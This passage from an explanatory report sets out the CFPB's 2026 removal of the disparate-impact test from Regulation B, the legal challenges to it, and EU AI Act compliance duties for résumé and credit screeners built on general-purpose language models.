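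The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. The regulation now states that ECOA doesn't provide for the test. The CFPB reads the act as prohibiting neutral criteria only if somebody designed or applied them as proxies for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people because of it. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

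The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of ECOA, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and the federal law against age discrimination at work, which both contain phrases about the effects of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, which the CFPB takes to refer to the lender's intent. In its view, the legislative history behind the effects test can't override that text.

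The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Regulators of both parties accepted the effects test for almost 50 years, and Congress amended ECOA several times without removing it. A Senate report on the act also cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that established disparate impact in employment law. NCLC adds that the employment statute in *Griggs* uses the same words as ECOA.

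That last point is weaker than the others because the employment statute also contains the phrase about adverse effects that ECOA lacks. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., noted this difference but declined to decide whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. Another appeals court has assumed that it does, without deciding. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so an applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

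Other laws also remain available:

| Law | Credit it covers | Disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Consumer and business credit | No, according to the CFPB; appeals courts have not settled it |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home-related loans | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| State credit and civil rights laws | Varies, and can include cards, car loans and personal loans | Yes in some states, including New York, California and Massachusetts |
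| Federal civil rights statutes of the 1800s | Contracts and property | No, the applicant must prove intent |

The federal housing department has proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but that would not undo the Supreme Court's decision that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A mortgage lender can therefore still face federal claims over unintended discriminatory effects. For a credit card or a car loan, the lender's exposure to such claims depends largely on the applicant's state.

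The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

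The change matters for a model's default behaviour because that behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. If a model learns to penalise certain ZIP codes, the applicant may be unable to show that anyone chose them as a proxy for race. The position is less clear if a model reacts to an applicant's name, which looks like disparate treatment, but a court would still have to decide whether the lender intended it. A lender that found the pattern in an audit and kept using the model would find it harder to argue that the pattern was unintentional.

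That possibility could discourage lenders from testing. The CFPB has signalled that lenders may still monitor outcomes by group and look for proxies. Husch Blackwell advises them to continue because some federal and state claims remain.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not anyone intends to discriminate. The Act classes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Most of the technical duties fall on the provider, the organisation that builds the system or puts it on the market. The employer or bank that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duties.

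The original 2024 text of the Act would have applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems. Providers should therefore use the date in the Act as amended in 2026.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, November 2026) examines what the Act's duties would require of a résumé screener. Researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo wrote the paper, which considers a provider that builds its screener on another company's general-purpose model without training it further. The model helps extract information from résumés, score applicants and produce a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The paper turns the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for the provider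 to answer.

| Duty | Evidence the screener's provider can collect | What it may need from the model's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Comparisons of results across demographic and language groups | Known risks and planned model updates |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Records of its test résumés, and tests that remove one attribute at a time | Contents and sources of the training data |
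| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Description of the pipeline and reasons for choosing its measures | Details of how the model was designed and trained |
| Records (Article 12) | Logs of inputs and outputs, with alerts for unusual patterns | Notice of changes that could explain a shift |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Limits on languages and résumé formats | Known limitations of the model |
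| Human oversight (Article 14) | Tools that help recruiters question a score | Access to the model's internal workings |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Version control, fallback systems and monitoring | Warning of faults and outages |

Some of this evidence would be easier to collect than to use. An alert for a gap between groups works only if the provider knows which groups applicants belong to, and a screener that strips out personal details lacks that information. Article 10 sets conditions under which a provider may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Human oversight may also achieve less than legislators hoped, since the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed a biased system as often as a fair one.

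### When the training data are out of reach

The provider in this example never trains a model, so Punzi and colleagues apply Article 10's questions to its test data. They ask, for instance, whether the test résumés represent real use, who labelled them and which languages they cover. Those questions are useful, but they don't address the text from which the model learned its default.

The vendor of the general-purpose model only has to give the provider a high-level account of the model, its development and the sources of its data. The vendor gives fuller documentation, including the training methods and the reasons for major design choices, to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a standard form but largely keeps this division. Trade-secret protection can restrict disclosure further. The provider is still legally responsible for showing that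 the finished screener complies.

Under the Act, the two companies should close the gap with a written agreement on information, technical access and other help. A small provider may have little power to negotiate one with a large vendor. The AI Office can recommend voluntary contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. A model with downloadable weights helps with some tests, such as examining its internal activity, but the weights alone don't reveal the training data.

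The missing training data matter less for measuring a bias than for explaining it. A provider can run name-swap tests through the vendor's ordinary service, as most of the researchers who found hiring biases did. But without the training data, it can't search the text for likely causes or rule out that the model saw its test résumés in training, and it may not know which untested groups to check. An unannounced model update is a more serious problem, because earlier test results may no longer apply. Punzi and colleagues recommend version control and monitoring for this reason.

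The lack of information also affects applicants. The Act gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of certain high-risk decisions, and the employer has to provide it. If the screener's provider can't tell how the model reached a score, the employer has little to pass on beyond the model's own account, which has the same weakness as in a credit refusal. Punzi and colleagues analyse these problems through an example and have not yet tested their checklist with providers who build such systems, so it is unclear how often the missing information would prevent compliance.

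### Bias and attack in the same rules

These rules differ in whether they bring bias and attack into one process:

| Rule | Unintended bias | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No specific check, though splitting outcomes by group can expose it | No specific check |
| OCC's November framework | Part of compliance and data governance | Part of cybersecurity |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Excluded, on the CFPB's reading | Not covered |
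| New York's Local Law 144 | Published impact ratios | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Mainly risk management and data governance | Mainly cybersecurity |

The AI Act goes furthest in combining them, because one provider must show that the same system meets all seven duties. The OCC's framework also groups compliance and cybersecurity under "Control", but as separate components that banks may adapt. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Such monitoring could detect both a small bias and a single successful attack.

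A provider can cover bias and security in the same file without testing them together. It could run its name-swap test on a plain prompt and its security test on a prompt with extra defences, then submit both results for the same product, even though such defences can change how a model judges honest candidates.

In a US bank, separate teams may do these checks. Validators could confirm that a credit score predicts repayment, and security staff could confirm that nobody has tampered with it, without either team comparing approval rates by race. The bank's fair-lending staff would make that comparison. The CFPB's new rule still permits their work but gives lenders less reason to fund it.
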